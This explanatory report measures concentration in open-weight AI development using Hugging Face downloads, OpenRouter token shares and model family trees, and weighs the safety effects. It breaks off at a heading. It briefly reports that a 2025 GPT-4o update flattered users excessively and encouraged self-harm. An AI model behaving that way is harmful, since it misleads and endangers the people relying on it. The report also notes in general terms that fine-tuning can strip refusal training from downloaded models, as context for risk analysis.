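# How concentrated open-weight AI development is, and what that means for safety

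## What open-weight development consists of and how concentration is measured

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight language models, and Stable Diffusion is an open-weight image generator. Closed models such as Anthropic's Claude stay on servers the developer controls, and users can only send requests to them. Companies, universities and hobbyists adapt open-weight models and share the results, mostly on Hugging Face, the largest model hub, which is a website that hosts models for download. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than two million public models there in 2025.

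Much open-weight development starts from a model that somebody else trained, so even with two million models, a few organisations could supply the foundations for nearly everyone. Whether they do, and whether that helps or hurts safety, depends on what one counts as production and how one adds it up.

### What a download gives

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training gradually adjusts them to improve the outputs, so the finished weights hold what the model has learned. Because the weights alone are just a very large file of numbers, the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes a model as the combination of its architecture (the plan of the calculations), its weights, and the code that runs them. The definition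 in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) also requires the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model reads, and enough code to obtain the probability that the model assigns to every possible output.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access to AI models. At the lowest level, the public cannot access the model at all. The second is a fixed application such as a chatbot, the third is an API (a channel through which other software sends requests), and the fourth is an API that also permits fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data). The fifth is downloadable weights. The top two add the training data and code, with or without restrictions on use.

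At the fifth level, the downloader controls the model. A company that serves a closed model can filter its inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, watch for abuse and close accounts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains that these safeguards fail once a model is downloaded, because the filters are separate programs that whoever runs the model can leave out. The downloader can also change the weights. Fine-tuning on harmful examples, and sometimes even on harmless ones, weakens the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Researchers have shown the same weakness in closed models through fine-tuning APIs, but there the provider handles the training data and can turn the job down. The same freedom also lets a hospital run a model without sending patient records to anyone, and lets scientists study a model's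 internal workings, which an API hides.

Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and cannot withdraw from people who have downloaded them. A hub can delete its page for a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person needs only one surviving copy. Fixes are also hard to spread, because nobody has to install a corrected version. A developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia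 AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls release "one-directional".

Having the weights is not always enough to run or change a model, though. The largest models need expensive hardware and skilled staff, so Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) gives three examples of changes that need more than the weights: rebuilding the model from a different mixture of data, changing its pretraining objective, and trying another architecture. An organisation that depends on fine-tuning other developers' releases reaches a "dead end" when those releases stop or their terms change. The number of organisations that train models from scratch therefore matters, even though anyone may copy what they publish.

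### Open-weight and open-source

People often call any downloadable model "open source", and much of the literature uses the term loosely. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition requires developers to publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The licence must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose.

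The definition does not require developers to release all their training data. The Open Source Initiative explains in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that some data, such as medical records, may be lawful to train on but not to share, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a small niche. Critics wanted full access to the data for reproducibility and security. When volunteers tested models against the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of missing components, unsuitable legal terms, or both.

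Open-source models are a subset of open-weight models, and most of the famous open-weight models fall outside it. A permissive licence does not make a model open-source, because a developer can attach one to weights whose training data remains secret. "Open-weight" is the more useful category for counting producers, since it covers everything that people can download and build on.

### From base model to user

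Open-weight development starts with a base model, from which other models are made. A company usually trains the base model from scratch at high cost, though non-profits such as the Allen Institute for AI also do this. Anything made from it by fine-tuning, adapting, merging or converting is called a derivative.

A fine-tune is a complete new set of weights, adjusted for a purpose such as legal drafting or a particular language. An adapter does a similar job with less computation. It is a small set of extra weights, trained without changing the base model, and it works only alongside that model. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), which maps the models on Hugging Face, shows adapters gradually replacing full fine-tunes among the derivatives of successive image generators. A merge combines the weights of two or more models. Companies, university groups and individual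 enthusiasts all make these derivatives, and individual users are now among the leading makers of popular new models on Hugging Face.

The next step is quantization, which stores each parameter at lower numerical precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough for many laptops. Repackagers such as lmstudio-community and mlx-community do much of this work. These are accounts or organisations that convert or quantize other people's models and republish them. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) describe them as a new layer of intermediaries and compare their role to that of cloud providers in ordinary computing, because they train no base models but influence which models ordinary users can run.

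Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found 147 models in the family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, counting IBM's own. Eighteen descend directly from the base model, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have descendants of their own, and the tree has five generations. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, the uploader names a new model's parent in a field called "base_model", and the hub infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized copy or a merge. If the uploader leaves the field empty, the link is missing from the tree.

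To produce any output, the weights need an inference engine, which is software that runs a trained model efficiently. Volunteers and company engineers write engines such as vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp together in public. Users may run the model at home or pay a hosting company to run it. Those who pay a host have API-level access, so the host sees their requests and can filter them, however open the model is.

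### Three measures of concentration

Suppose that five producers share a market, with 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 percent of all downloads. The simplest measure is the top-k share, the part of the total held by the k largest. Write s₁ for the largest share, s₂ for the next and so on:

Top-k share = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ

Here the top-1 share is 60 percent and the top-3 share is 90 percent. The top-3 share is easy to understand, but it would still be 90 percent if the three leaders held 30 percent each.

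The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) removes that blind spot by squaring every share before adding:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

For the invented market this gives 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.415. A single producer would score 1, and many small ones would score close to 0. The inverse, 1/0.415, is about 2.4, so the market is as concentrated as one with 2.4 producers of equal size. Competition authorities use percentages instead of fractions, which multiplies the index by 10,000, so the invented market scores 4,150. The U.S. Department of Justice considers a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800 (*Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*). These thresholds concern the sale of products, and a free download is not a sale, so they are only a rough guide for open-weight models.

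Because the HHI squares market shares, it rises by 2ab when producers with shares a and b combine. In an example from ProMarket (2024), a merger between firms with 15 and 10 percent of a market raises its HHI from 1,800 points to 2,100. If the leader in the invented market bought the runner-up, the HHI would rise by 2 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.24, from 0.415 to 0.655.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality among all participants, from 0 when everyone has the same to nearly 1 when one has everything. Number the producers from the smallest, 1, to the largest, n, and let r₁ to rₙ be their shares in that order:

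Gini = 2 × (1·r₁ + 2·r₂ + … + n·rₙ) / n − (n + 1) / n

The sum in brackets is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.80 + 3.00 = 4.25, so the Gini coefficient is 8.5/5 − 6/5 = 0.50.

Now suppose a thousand hobbyists enter and together take 1 percent of downloads, while the original five split the other 99 percent in the same proportions as before.

| Measure | Five producers | The same five and 1,000 tiny ones |
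|---|---|---|
| Top-1 share | 60% | 59.4% |
| Top-3 share | 90% | 89.1% |
| HHI | 0.415 | 0.407 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.50 | 0.99 |

When a thousand tiny participants join a market, the leaders' shares shrink very slightly, and so does the HHI. The Gini coefficient rises almost to its maximum, because a thousand participants now hold next to nothing. The reverse can also happen. If two producers each hold half the market, the Gini coefficient is 0, meaning perfect equality, while the HHI is 0.5. Longpre and colleagues explain that the HHI emphasizes the leaders, while the Gini coefficient weighs all participants.

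By Hugging Face's count, about half the models on its hub have fewer than 200 downloads. Longpre and colleagues excluded such models from their data, which reduced the number of models from 1.88 million to 851,000 but kept 97.6 percent of downloads. Excluding these models barely changes the HHI but lowers the Gini coefficient, so a Gini figure for open-weight models means little unless the cut-off is also reported.

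### Three choices that decide the answer

The same records can yield a concentrated market or a scattered one, depending on how researchers count.

Researchers measuring concentration must first choose which layer of open-weight development to study. Longpre and colleagues cover nearly everything that people download from Hugging Face, including image generators and small classifiers. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, follow only about 1,500 prominent language models, reasoning that small specialised models can dominate the totals with little effect on the technology. When they count derivatives, they also leave out copies that repackagers have converted for local use. Model downloads don't measure concentration in the development of inference engines, so the natural measure there is how code contributions are divided among contributors.

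The next choice is whether to measure concentration by model, developer or country. Suppose the leader's 60 percent comes from three equally popular models and every other producer has one model. The HHI is then 0.175 by model and 0.415 by developer. If the leader and the two smallest producers are based in one country and the other two in another, the HHI by country is 0.58. Measuring by country is also harder because someone has to assign each producer to one. Lambert and Brand use the headquarters of the releasing organisation, which they call an imperfect proxy. Longpre and colleagues also use headquarters for organisations but keep separate categories for international online groups and unaffiliated individuals, so a hobbyist's upload adds to no country's total.

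Measured concentration also depends on who gets credit for a download. A download of a quantized Llama model could be credited to the repackager or to Meta. Longpre and colleagues regard both choices as valid, and for some analyses they trace each model back to its base model and credit that model's maker, a rule they call "Recursive Model Attribution". If the runner-up in the invented market only quantizes the leader's models, this rule raises the HHI from 0.415 to 0.655, the same increase a takeover would cause. The better rule depends on the purpose. Crediting the base model's maker is better for finding whose choice of training data reaches the most users, while crediting the uploader is better for assessing the risk that a tampered file will reach many users.

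### Why the number of producers matters for safety

On one view, concentration helps safety because few producers are easier to oversee. A regulator who wants models tested before release has only a handful of companies to deal with, and can apply rules after release through a dominant hub. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) described Hugging Face as a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy. On the other view, each of those few producers is a single point of failure. Tse and colleagues warn that when a large share of applications is built on a small number of base models, a bias or security weakness in one model can make many applications fail together. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) adds that when developers withhold data and code, their design decisions become everyone's defaults. Both views can be right, since the first depends on checks before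 release and the second on how well flaws survive in derivatives. Both mainly concern the makers of base models, and regulating those makers does not reach a volunteer who strips the safeguards from a copy and uploads it under a new name.

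## What download and usage records show

Hugging Face's logs of downloads from its hub go back to June 2020 and cover open-weight models more fully than any other record. Researchers using them have reached very different conclusions about concentration. In one count, the biggest uploader of new models has 16 percent of downloads, and independent hobbyists account for much of the rest. In another, a single Chinese company has more than twice the downloads of eight rivals combined. Both counts are careful, and they differ mainly in which models they include and how they treat repeated downloads.

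### Five years of downloads

Longpre and colleagues' November 2025 paper has the longest series of download counts, covering 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Anyone can look up a model's downloads over the past 30 days, but the older weekly counts are in internal databases at Hugging Face, where four of the paper's nine authors work.

Raw download counts would mislead, so the team filtered them. Each user adds at most one download per model per day, so a server that fetches the same file fifty times in an afternoon counts once. A download also counts only if the model was less than a year old at the time. Models from before 2023 get enormous numbers of downloads from old software that loads them automatically and does nothing useful with them. For example, the testing routine of the inference engine vLLM keeps downloading OPT-125M, a small Meta model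 from 2022. Where the analysis passes credit to base models, a model that lists several parents passes all of its credit to the first. If a parent is no longer on the hub, the derivative keeps the credit.

The one-year window is the most debatable of these choices. It suits the question of which new models people are adopting better than the question of which models software depends on, because a program that loads a 2018 model every night would still load something harmful if somebody tampered with the file. In a later version of the paper, Longpre and colleagues repeated the analysis with no window and with a six-month window. With no window, old models such as BERT (Google's text model of 2018) and CLIP (OpenAI's model for matching images to text) stay prominent for years. With the six-month window, the main result is sharper, with concentration falling through the diffusion period and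 rising again in 2025.

The paper divides the five years into three periods. In the first, which lasted until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 percent of downloads, the United States had over 60 percent, and the 100 largest developers had more than 90 percent. People mostly downloaded small models that classify text or turn it into numbers for search engines.

The text gives the 2021 HHI as around 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers, and the later version keeps that wording. The two numbers must have been swapped. An HHI can't exceed the largest single share, so 0.6 for developers would require one developer to have at least 60 percent of downloads, but the paper gives the top three a combined share of no more than 60 percent. A figure of 0.3 for countries is also impossible, because the US share is above 60 percent and alone contributes more than 0.36. With the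 numbers swapped, the HHI values agree with the paper's shares.

The second period began with the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. Models of its type rose from under 1 percent of downloads to 20 percent within a year. Thousands of people trained adapters for it, often to reproduce a particular artistic style, which a hobbyist could do on modest hardware. Developers outside the top 20 increased their share of downloads from about 20 percent to more than 50 percent, and the HHI fell steeply, especially in early 2024.

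The team labelled 2,875 models by hand to see what kinds of organisation gained. Each model ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one of 265 weeks, and together they account for 49.6 percent of all downloads. The table shows who uploaded them.

| Uploader | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Individual users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
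| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |

The paper describes this as industry's share of development falling from 70 to 37 percent while unaffiliated users' share rose from 17 to 39 percent. But these are shares of downloads among popular models, and companies may still do most of the expensive training. Three quarters of industry's fall came between 2022 and 2023, when image generation took off. Individual users' share has barely changed since 2024.

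Hugging Face's Spring 2026 report attributes the same 49.6 percent of downloads to "the top 200 most downloaded models", which it calls 0.01 percent of the hub. This looks like a mistake, because the original study attributes that share to 2,875 models, about 0.15 percent of the hub. Downloads are still highly concentrated if 2,875 models account for about half of them, but that is about fourteen times the report's 200.

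The third period started in late 2024. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese organisations had 17.1 percent of downloads and American ones 15.8 percent, the first time China had led. DeepSeek and Qwen alone had 14 percent. Concentration among models, developers and countries rose again in 2025. Longpre and colleagues suggest a cycle in which a new technique spreads downloads out, and they then concentrate again around the next leaders.

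The paper lists the ten largest uploaders for that year, with shares of 16.4, 9.6, 5.4, 4.6, 3.6, 3.4, 3.1, 2.6, 2.5 and 2.2 percent, or 53.4 percent in total. The squares of these shares add up to 0.046. The remaining uploaders have at most 2.2 percent each, so they can add no more than 0.010. The HHI for uploaders of new models is therefore between 0.046 and 0.057, about as concentrated as a market of 18 to 22 equal producers and well below the 0.10 threshold for moderate concentration. This calculation credits whoever uploaded the file. The largest uploader, lmstudio-community, is a repackager, so crediting the makers of base models instead would raise the result.

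Downloads have also shifted towards models with less public information about their training data. Up to 2022, 79.3 percent of downloads in the labelled sample went to models whose training data was both documented and available. In 2025 that share was 39.8 percent, while 43.1 percent went to models with no information disclosed about their data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe required by the open-source definition. So the weights are spreading more widely while outsiders find it harder to check how the leading producers made them.

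### The lead of one company in language models

Lambert and Brand's ATOM Report starts with the models that followed ChatGPT and leaves out the image generators, style adapters and text classifiers that make up much of what Longpre and colleagues count. The report is part of the ATOM Project, which argues for more open models from American developers, so Lambert and Brand have a stake in showing how far the United States has fallen behind. They publish the list of models they track, so others can check the selection.

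Cumulative downloads of Chinese language models rose from 97 million in March 2025 to 1.15 billion in March 2026. Over the same year, downloads of American models rose from 177 million to 723 million, and those of European models from 65 million to 163 million. Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025.

No region has led downloads for long. After ChatGPT appeared, Europe took the lead with models from the French company Mistral, then the United States took it with Meta's Llama 3, and then China took it with DeepSeek and Qwen. Each region had more than half of downloads while it led. Qwen overtook Llama only in September 2025, with 325.4 million downloads to Llama's 323.7 million. Six months later, Qwen had 942.1 million and Llama had 476.0 million.

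The growth since mid-2025 is probably somewhat overstated. Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from the monthly history that Hugging Face supplied up to July 2025, but they do not filter the daily figures they have collected themselves since August 2025. The totals since then therefore include any bursts of automated downloads. Every request for a model file also counts, even when the same machine makes it repeatedly.

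The starkest figure in the ATOM Report is for February 2026, when Qwen had 153.6 million downloads and the next eight major organisations had 71.2 million together. This is enough to bound the HHI for those nine. Qwen's share is 153.6 out of 224.8 million, or 0.683, and the other eight share the remaining 0.317. The index is lowest if the eight are equal and highest if one of them has nearly everything:

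Lowest: 0.683² + 8 × (0.317/8)² = 0.467 + 0.013 = 0.48

Highest: 0.683² + 0.317² = 0.467 + 0.100 = 0.57

The market for leading language models is therefore about as concentrated as one with two equal producers. Other figures in the ATOM Report narrow the range a little. Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI together had 32.8 million downloads that month. If the other two organisations were Meta and DeepSeek, as in the report's December 2025 comparison, they had the remaining 38.4 million, and the HHI was between 0.485 and 0.52.

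One weakness of that calculation is that Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February, and a launch inflates a company's share of downloads that month. In December 2025, Qwen had 87.5 million downloads and eight rivals had 61.3 million combined, which gives an HHI between 0.37 and 0.52, depending on how the rivals' downloads were split.

A bigger problem is that the eight rivals named for December do not include Google or Microsoft. Google's models had 418 million downloads in 2026 by mid-August, against Meta's 227 million, according to Hugging Face counts that Fortune (2026) reported. Google's total may include old models such as BERT, however. If Google, Microsoft and all the smaller developers together had a fifth of language-model downloads, split among many of them, every share in the calculation would shrink by a fifth. The HHI would then fall to between 0.31 and 0.36, still far above the 0.18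 threshold for high concentration.

An October 2026 tally supports the lower range. *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), from The Stochastic Parrot, a site run by software, attributes half the downloads of the language models it tracks to Qwen and 5 percent to Meta, down from 30 percent. A half share alone puts the HHI at 0.25 or higher.

Qwen's lead also comes mostly from small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75 percent of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, and in February 2026 six small Qwen3 models alone had as many downloads as Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. The ATOM Report lists the ten most downloaded models in each size class as of May 2026, and adding up those lists by developer gives a different leader in each of the largest classes.

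| Parameters | Leader's share of the top ten's downloads | Runner-up's share |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Alibaba, 62% | Google, 18% |
| 1–5 billion | Alibaba, 81% | Meta, 19% |
| 7–9 billion | Alibaba, 45% | Meta, 41% |
| 10–50 billion | Alibaba, 40% | OpenAI, 25% |
| 50–100 billion | Meta, 55% | Alibaba, 32% |
| 100–250 billion | OpenAI, 48% | Mistral, 27% |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek, 60% | Meta, 21% |

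These shares somewhat overstate each leader's position because they leave out everything below tenth place. Among all tracked models above 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek's share was 47 percent by March 2026. DeepSeek's lead still matters for safety because the most capable open-weight models are usually among the largest. A regulator who assumed that Alibaba dominated at every size would focus on the wrong company for the models most able to help with serious misuse.

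Comparing a new model with the established ones is harder, because small models collect far more downloads than large ones simply by being cheap to run. Lambert and Brand therefore built a Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM:

RAM = downloads of the model t days after release / downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age

A score above 1 means the model is ahead of the tenth-ranked model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3 after 180 days, and Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 20.2 after 30 days. DeepSeek V3.2, from the developer that leads the largest class, stayed below 1 throughout. These scores suggest that a newcomer that can afford to train a good large model can still win users quickly.

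### Token shares on OpenRouter

Download counts measure how often a model is copied. Token shares, meaning each model's share of the text a service processes, come closer to measuring how much it is used. The best public source for them is OpenRouter, a company that gives software developers access to many providers' models through one service. It supplied Lambert and Brand with data on the ten most used open models in each month.

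Usage there has been more volatile than downloads, and its leaders are different. Meta had 37.4 percent of tokens in January 2025 and none by August. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 accounted for as much as 75.6 percent in June 2025, which alone puts the HHI at 0.57 or more. By January 2026 DeepSeek was down to 31.1 percent. Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electronics, had 27.2 percent a month after releasing MiMo-V2-Flash, its first model to reach the rankings.

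If no other developer was ahead of Xiaomi, the January HHI lay between about 0.19 and 0.27. Thus, in the middle of 2025, usage on OpenRouter was at least as concentrated as downloads, but half a year later it was clearly less concentrated. A developer who calls models through OpenRouter can switch models by editing a line of code, while a company that has fine-tuned a downloaded model and built its own servers around it has much more to redo.

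Chinese developers as a group have held their lead more steadily than any single company. Their share of tokens rose from 2.8 percent to over 70 percent in 14 months. *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, an article by 龙 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that by mid-2026 the six most used models on OpenRouter, open or closed, all came from Chinese firms, including Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh.

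OpenRouter's data cover only a narrow part of usage, however. A developer with many moderately popular models can drop out of a top-ten list, so the true shares are more even than the reported ones. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter but decided against it, because its users and selection of models are limited and its figures are skewed towards models unavailable through an API elsewhere. The data also exclude large firms that run models on their own hardware.

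### Why China's share is 17 percent in one study and 41 in another

Hugging Face's Spring 2026 report attributed 41 percent of downloads from its hub over the previous year to Chinese models. A few months earlier, Longpre and colleagues, several of whom also co-wrote the Hugging Face report, had put the Chinese share of downloads from the same hub at 17.1 percent.

The gap is partly due to timing. According to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, a summary of the Spring report, the 41 percent figure covers February 2025 to February 2026, with the United States at 36.5 percent. The 17.1 percent figure covers models from August 2024 to August 2025. Most of Qwen's growth came between those windows.

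The treatment of hobbyists explains more of the difference. In Longpre and colleagues' count, individual users had 33.8 percent of recent downloads and international online groups had 23.8 percent, which leaves 42.4 percent for all countries together. China's 17.1 points are 40 percent of that remainder and America's 15.8 points are 37 percent, close to the figures in the Spring report. This cannot be the entire explanation, because China and the United States together have 77.5 percent in the Spring report, and the other 22.5 percent must cover Europe, South Korea and any hobbyists it counts. But hobbyists clearly have less weight in the Spring report, which does not explain how it counted.

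Repeated downloads probably explain why the published counts differ from the cleaned data. Longpre and colleagues run a public dashboard on Hugging Face's published counts, which are not limited to one download per user per day. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reported figures that seem to come from this dashboard, with China at 2.7 billion downloads (44.2 percent), the United States at 27.9 percent and individual users at only 13.9 percent. Those figures imply a total of about 6.1 billion, compared with 2.2 billion in the cleaned data for the full five years. Automated systems download company models repeatedly, while a person who wants an image style downloads it once, so raw counts favour companies.

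| Count | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, all new models, one download per user per day | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| The same, leaving out users and online groups | 40% | 37% |
| Dashboard figures in The Decoder | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Hugging Face, Spring 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Lambert and Brand, language models, cumulative to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

China leads in every row, and all the rows are accurate. The language-model figure is probably the most useful for judging whose training choices reach the most people, since hobbyists' models mostly build on someone else's. The 17 percent figure is a better guide to how many independent developers a safety rule would have to reach, because over half of new-model downloads are of models from people and groups not attributed to any country.

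### The hub's counts in 2026 and Alibaba's claim

theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, reports that the hub had 2.96 million public models by August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January. It also reports that 1.5 percent of repositories account for 99.2 percent of downloads, while 85.6 percent of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Downloads are extremely concentrated as measured by the Gini coefficient, but 1.5 percent of the hub is about 44,000 repositories, so these figures don't show whether a few producers control supply.

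These figures also fit poorly with the earlier study. If 14.4 percent of 2.96 million models had passed 200 downloads, that is about 426,000 models, but Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 a year earlier. Lifetime downloads do not go down, so unless the hub lost hundreds of thousands of these models, the two studies must have counted differently.

An analysis posted on Hugging Face in late 2025 measured concentration among producers more closely, finding that the 50 most downloaded accounts received 80.22 percent of all downloads. That share includes old models and automated traffic, both of which favour established organisations.

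No model from 2026 had reached the 25 most downloaded by August, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), an automated summary of the hub's Summer report. Models under 1 billion parameters had 83 percent of all-time downloads. Hugging Face reports that engagement with a new model peaks almost at once and lasts about six weeks on average. A top-25 list by downloads therefore reflects what software was built to load years ago and is a poor guide to what people are choosing now.

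Hugging Face hosted more than 3 million models when it published its Fall 2026 report on 30 November. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary, reports that Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi make up most of the hub's most popular open models. Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August, received over 13,000 likes in its first month, the fastest start of any model on the hub. Hugging Face warns that likes, which measure attention, do not always match usage.

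Alibaba said in an emailed statement in August 2026, reported by Fortune, that its open-weight models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. That averages 500 million a month, more than three times Qwen's 153.6 million in February, which was a launch month. The six-month total is also about three times all the Qwen downloads Lambert and Brand counted from November 2023 to March 2026.

Alibaba's figure of 3 billion could still be true. The company has its own model hub, ModelScope, and its total may include those downloads as well as image and video models that the ATOM Report leaves out. But the hub's data does not confirm the figure, and Alibaba has an obvious interest in a high number. The Fortune article sets the 3 billion beside Google's 418 million and Meta's 227 million, which would give Alibaba 82 percent of the three companies' downloads. These figures aren't comparable, because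 Alibaba counted its own downloads and Hugging Face counted the others.

### What downloads miss

A download count reflects both how many systems use a model and how often machines request the file. Software developers run automatic tests whenever they change their code, and each run may download a small model again. Lambert and Brand think this inflates the counts of small models most, and may also inflate the count of a small model with an unusual architecture, because test suites use it to stand in for its entire family. They estimate that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times the downloads of one with 400 billion. The problem may be growing, because coding agents have become a direct source of traffic on the hub, according to The AI Wire.

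Stored copies, by contrast, cause download counts to understate use. A company can download DeepSeek-R1 once, store it on its own servers and answer millions of requests with it, and cloud services do the same for their customers. Each case may add one download to the record. Hugging Face's counts also leave out downloads from other hubs, most importantly ModelScope, which many users in China rely on. The counts therefore overstate the use of small models that automated systems fetch, which raises Qwen's total, and understate the use of large models served privately and of models that people download inside China.

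The historical record is also incomplete. Longpre and colleagues could include only models that were still public when they collected their data, so any model its maker had withdrawn or made private by then is missing from the earlier years too. The data therefore can't show how far a withdrawn model had spread, which a safety researcher might want to know.

Lambert and Brand answer that every usage measure they can find correlates strongly with downloads. The evidence supports them for countries, since Chinese models lead in both downloads and tokens, but it is weaker for individual developers. Meta ranked second in cumulative downloads in March 2026, although it had dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten the summer before. Xiaomi reached a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens while barely appearing in download totals.

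The hub is a better record of where models come from than of who runs them. The largest gap in the records is private deployment, which no public source measures. Users can remove safeguards there without anyone noticing, so the records are thinnest for the uses most relevant to misuse.

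## What model family trees show about fine-tunes and repackaged copies

Download logs don't show what people make from a model after downloading it. To find out, researchers use the family trees that Hugging Face builds from uploaders' descriptions of their own models. Lambert and Brand found that Alibaba's Qwen was the starting point for 69 percent of new derivatives of the leading language models in February 2026, up from 1 percent two years earlier.

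### How a derivative gets a parent

Each link in a family tree comes from a Hugging Face tag that records the parent an uploader named when publishing a model. Laufer and colleagues collected the tags of all 1.86 million models on the hub in 2025 and linked each child to its parent.

This method finds only the relatives that uploaders declare. Laufer and colleagues found that a third of all models have no model card, the document describing a model on its page, and that models without relatives in the trees are far more likely to lack one. Undeclared descendants are therefore probably most common among the least documented uploads, where safety researchers have little other information.

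The trees also put closely related models in separate families. Developers often release a generation of models in several sizes, each with its own page, so Laufer and colleagues treat Alibaba's Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B as the start of two different families. Counting all the models built on Alibaba's requires adding its families together.

Junk uploads cause a different kind of error. Lambert and Brand count only derivatives with more than five lifetime downloads. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes that threshold as a sign of a meaningful fine-tune, but a burst of spam in June 2024 got past it. The ATOM Report elsewhere says Qwen became the first choice of base model "as early as June 2024", the month of the spam. The report's own figures show Meta leading in new derivatives throughout the second half of 2024, so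 the June date is best ignored.

Researchers must also decide whether to count converted copies. A fine-tune has been trained further, while a converted copy is the same model in another file, quantized or rewritten in a format such as GGUF (for llama.cpp) or MLX (for Apple computers). Both can carry a tag naming their parent model. Counting copies measures how widely people have packaged a model for use, while excluding them comes closer to measuring how much people have developed it.

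The choice matters more each year. In the first seven months of 2026, the number of repositories on the hub grew by 21.5 percent, while the number that declare the GGUF library grew by 464 percent. These figures come from Hugging Face's Summer 2026 report. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, summarises the report at length.

### Short, wide trees

Most family trees in Laufer and colleagues' data are shallow, with many models descending directly from one parent, but a few lineages run to nearly 40 generations.

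Family trees of fine-tuned models are mostly shallow. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 links between a parent and its fine-tune. In 40,922 of these, the parent was itself a fine-tune of another model, and in 10,965 the grandparent was too. By these counts, about 79 percent of fine-tunes start from a model with no recorded fine-tuning parent, and only 6 percent are three or more steps down. Adapters and quantized copies are even less likely to have descendants, so the paper leaves them out of these counts.

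People who modify models therefore mostly start from the original release and rarely from each other's versions. A fault in a popular base model can pass to thousands of models derived from it, while one introduced by a hobbyist can usually pass to only a few.

Derivatives are also less well documented than their parents. On average, a parent's model card is about twice as long as its child's, and about 30 percent of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". In 15 percent of the 320,065 parent-child pairs whose licences the paper compares, the child has a different licence, usually a looser one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who redistributes the model to include its terms, which prohibit certain uses. Gemma derivatives that change licence most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such restrictions. Laufer and colleagues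 suggest that the pull towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal enforcement.

Derivatives also tend to support fewer languages than their parents, and most of the change is towards English. Laufer and colleagues found no similar shift towards Chinese, although Chinese developers were releasing more and more models. People who build on a Chinese model are often making something for English speakers.

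The tags and other descriptions of two fine-tunes of the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent's. One likely reason is that fine-tuners use the same few software libraries, which fill in the same fields in the same way. The resemblance does not establish that the models behave alike.

### From Mistral to Llama to Qwen

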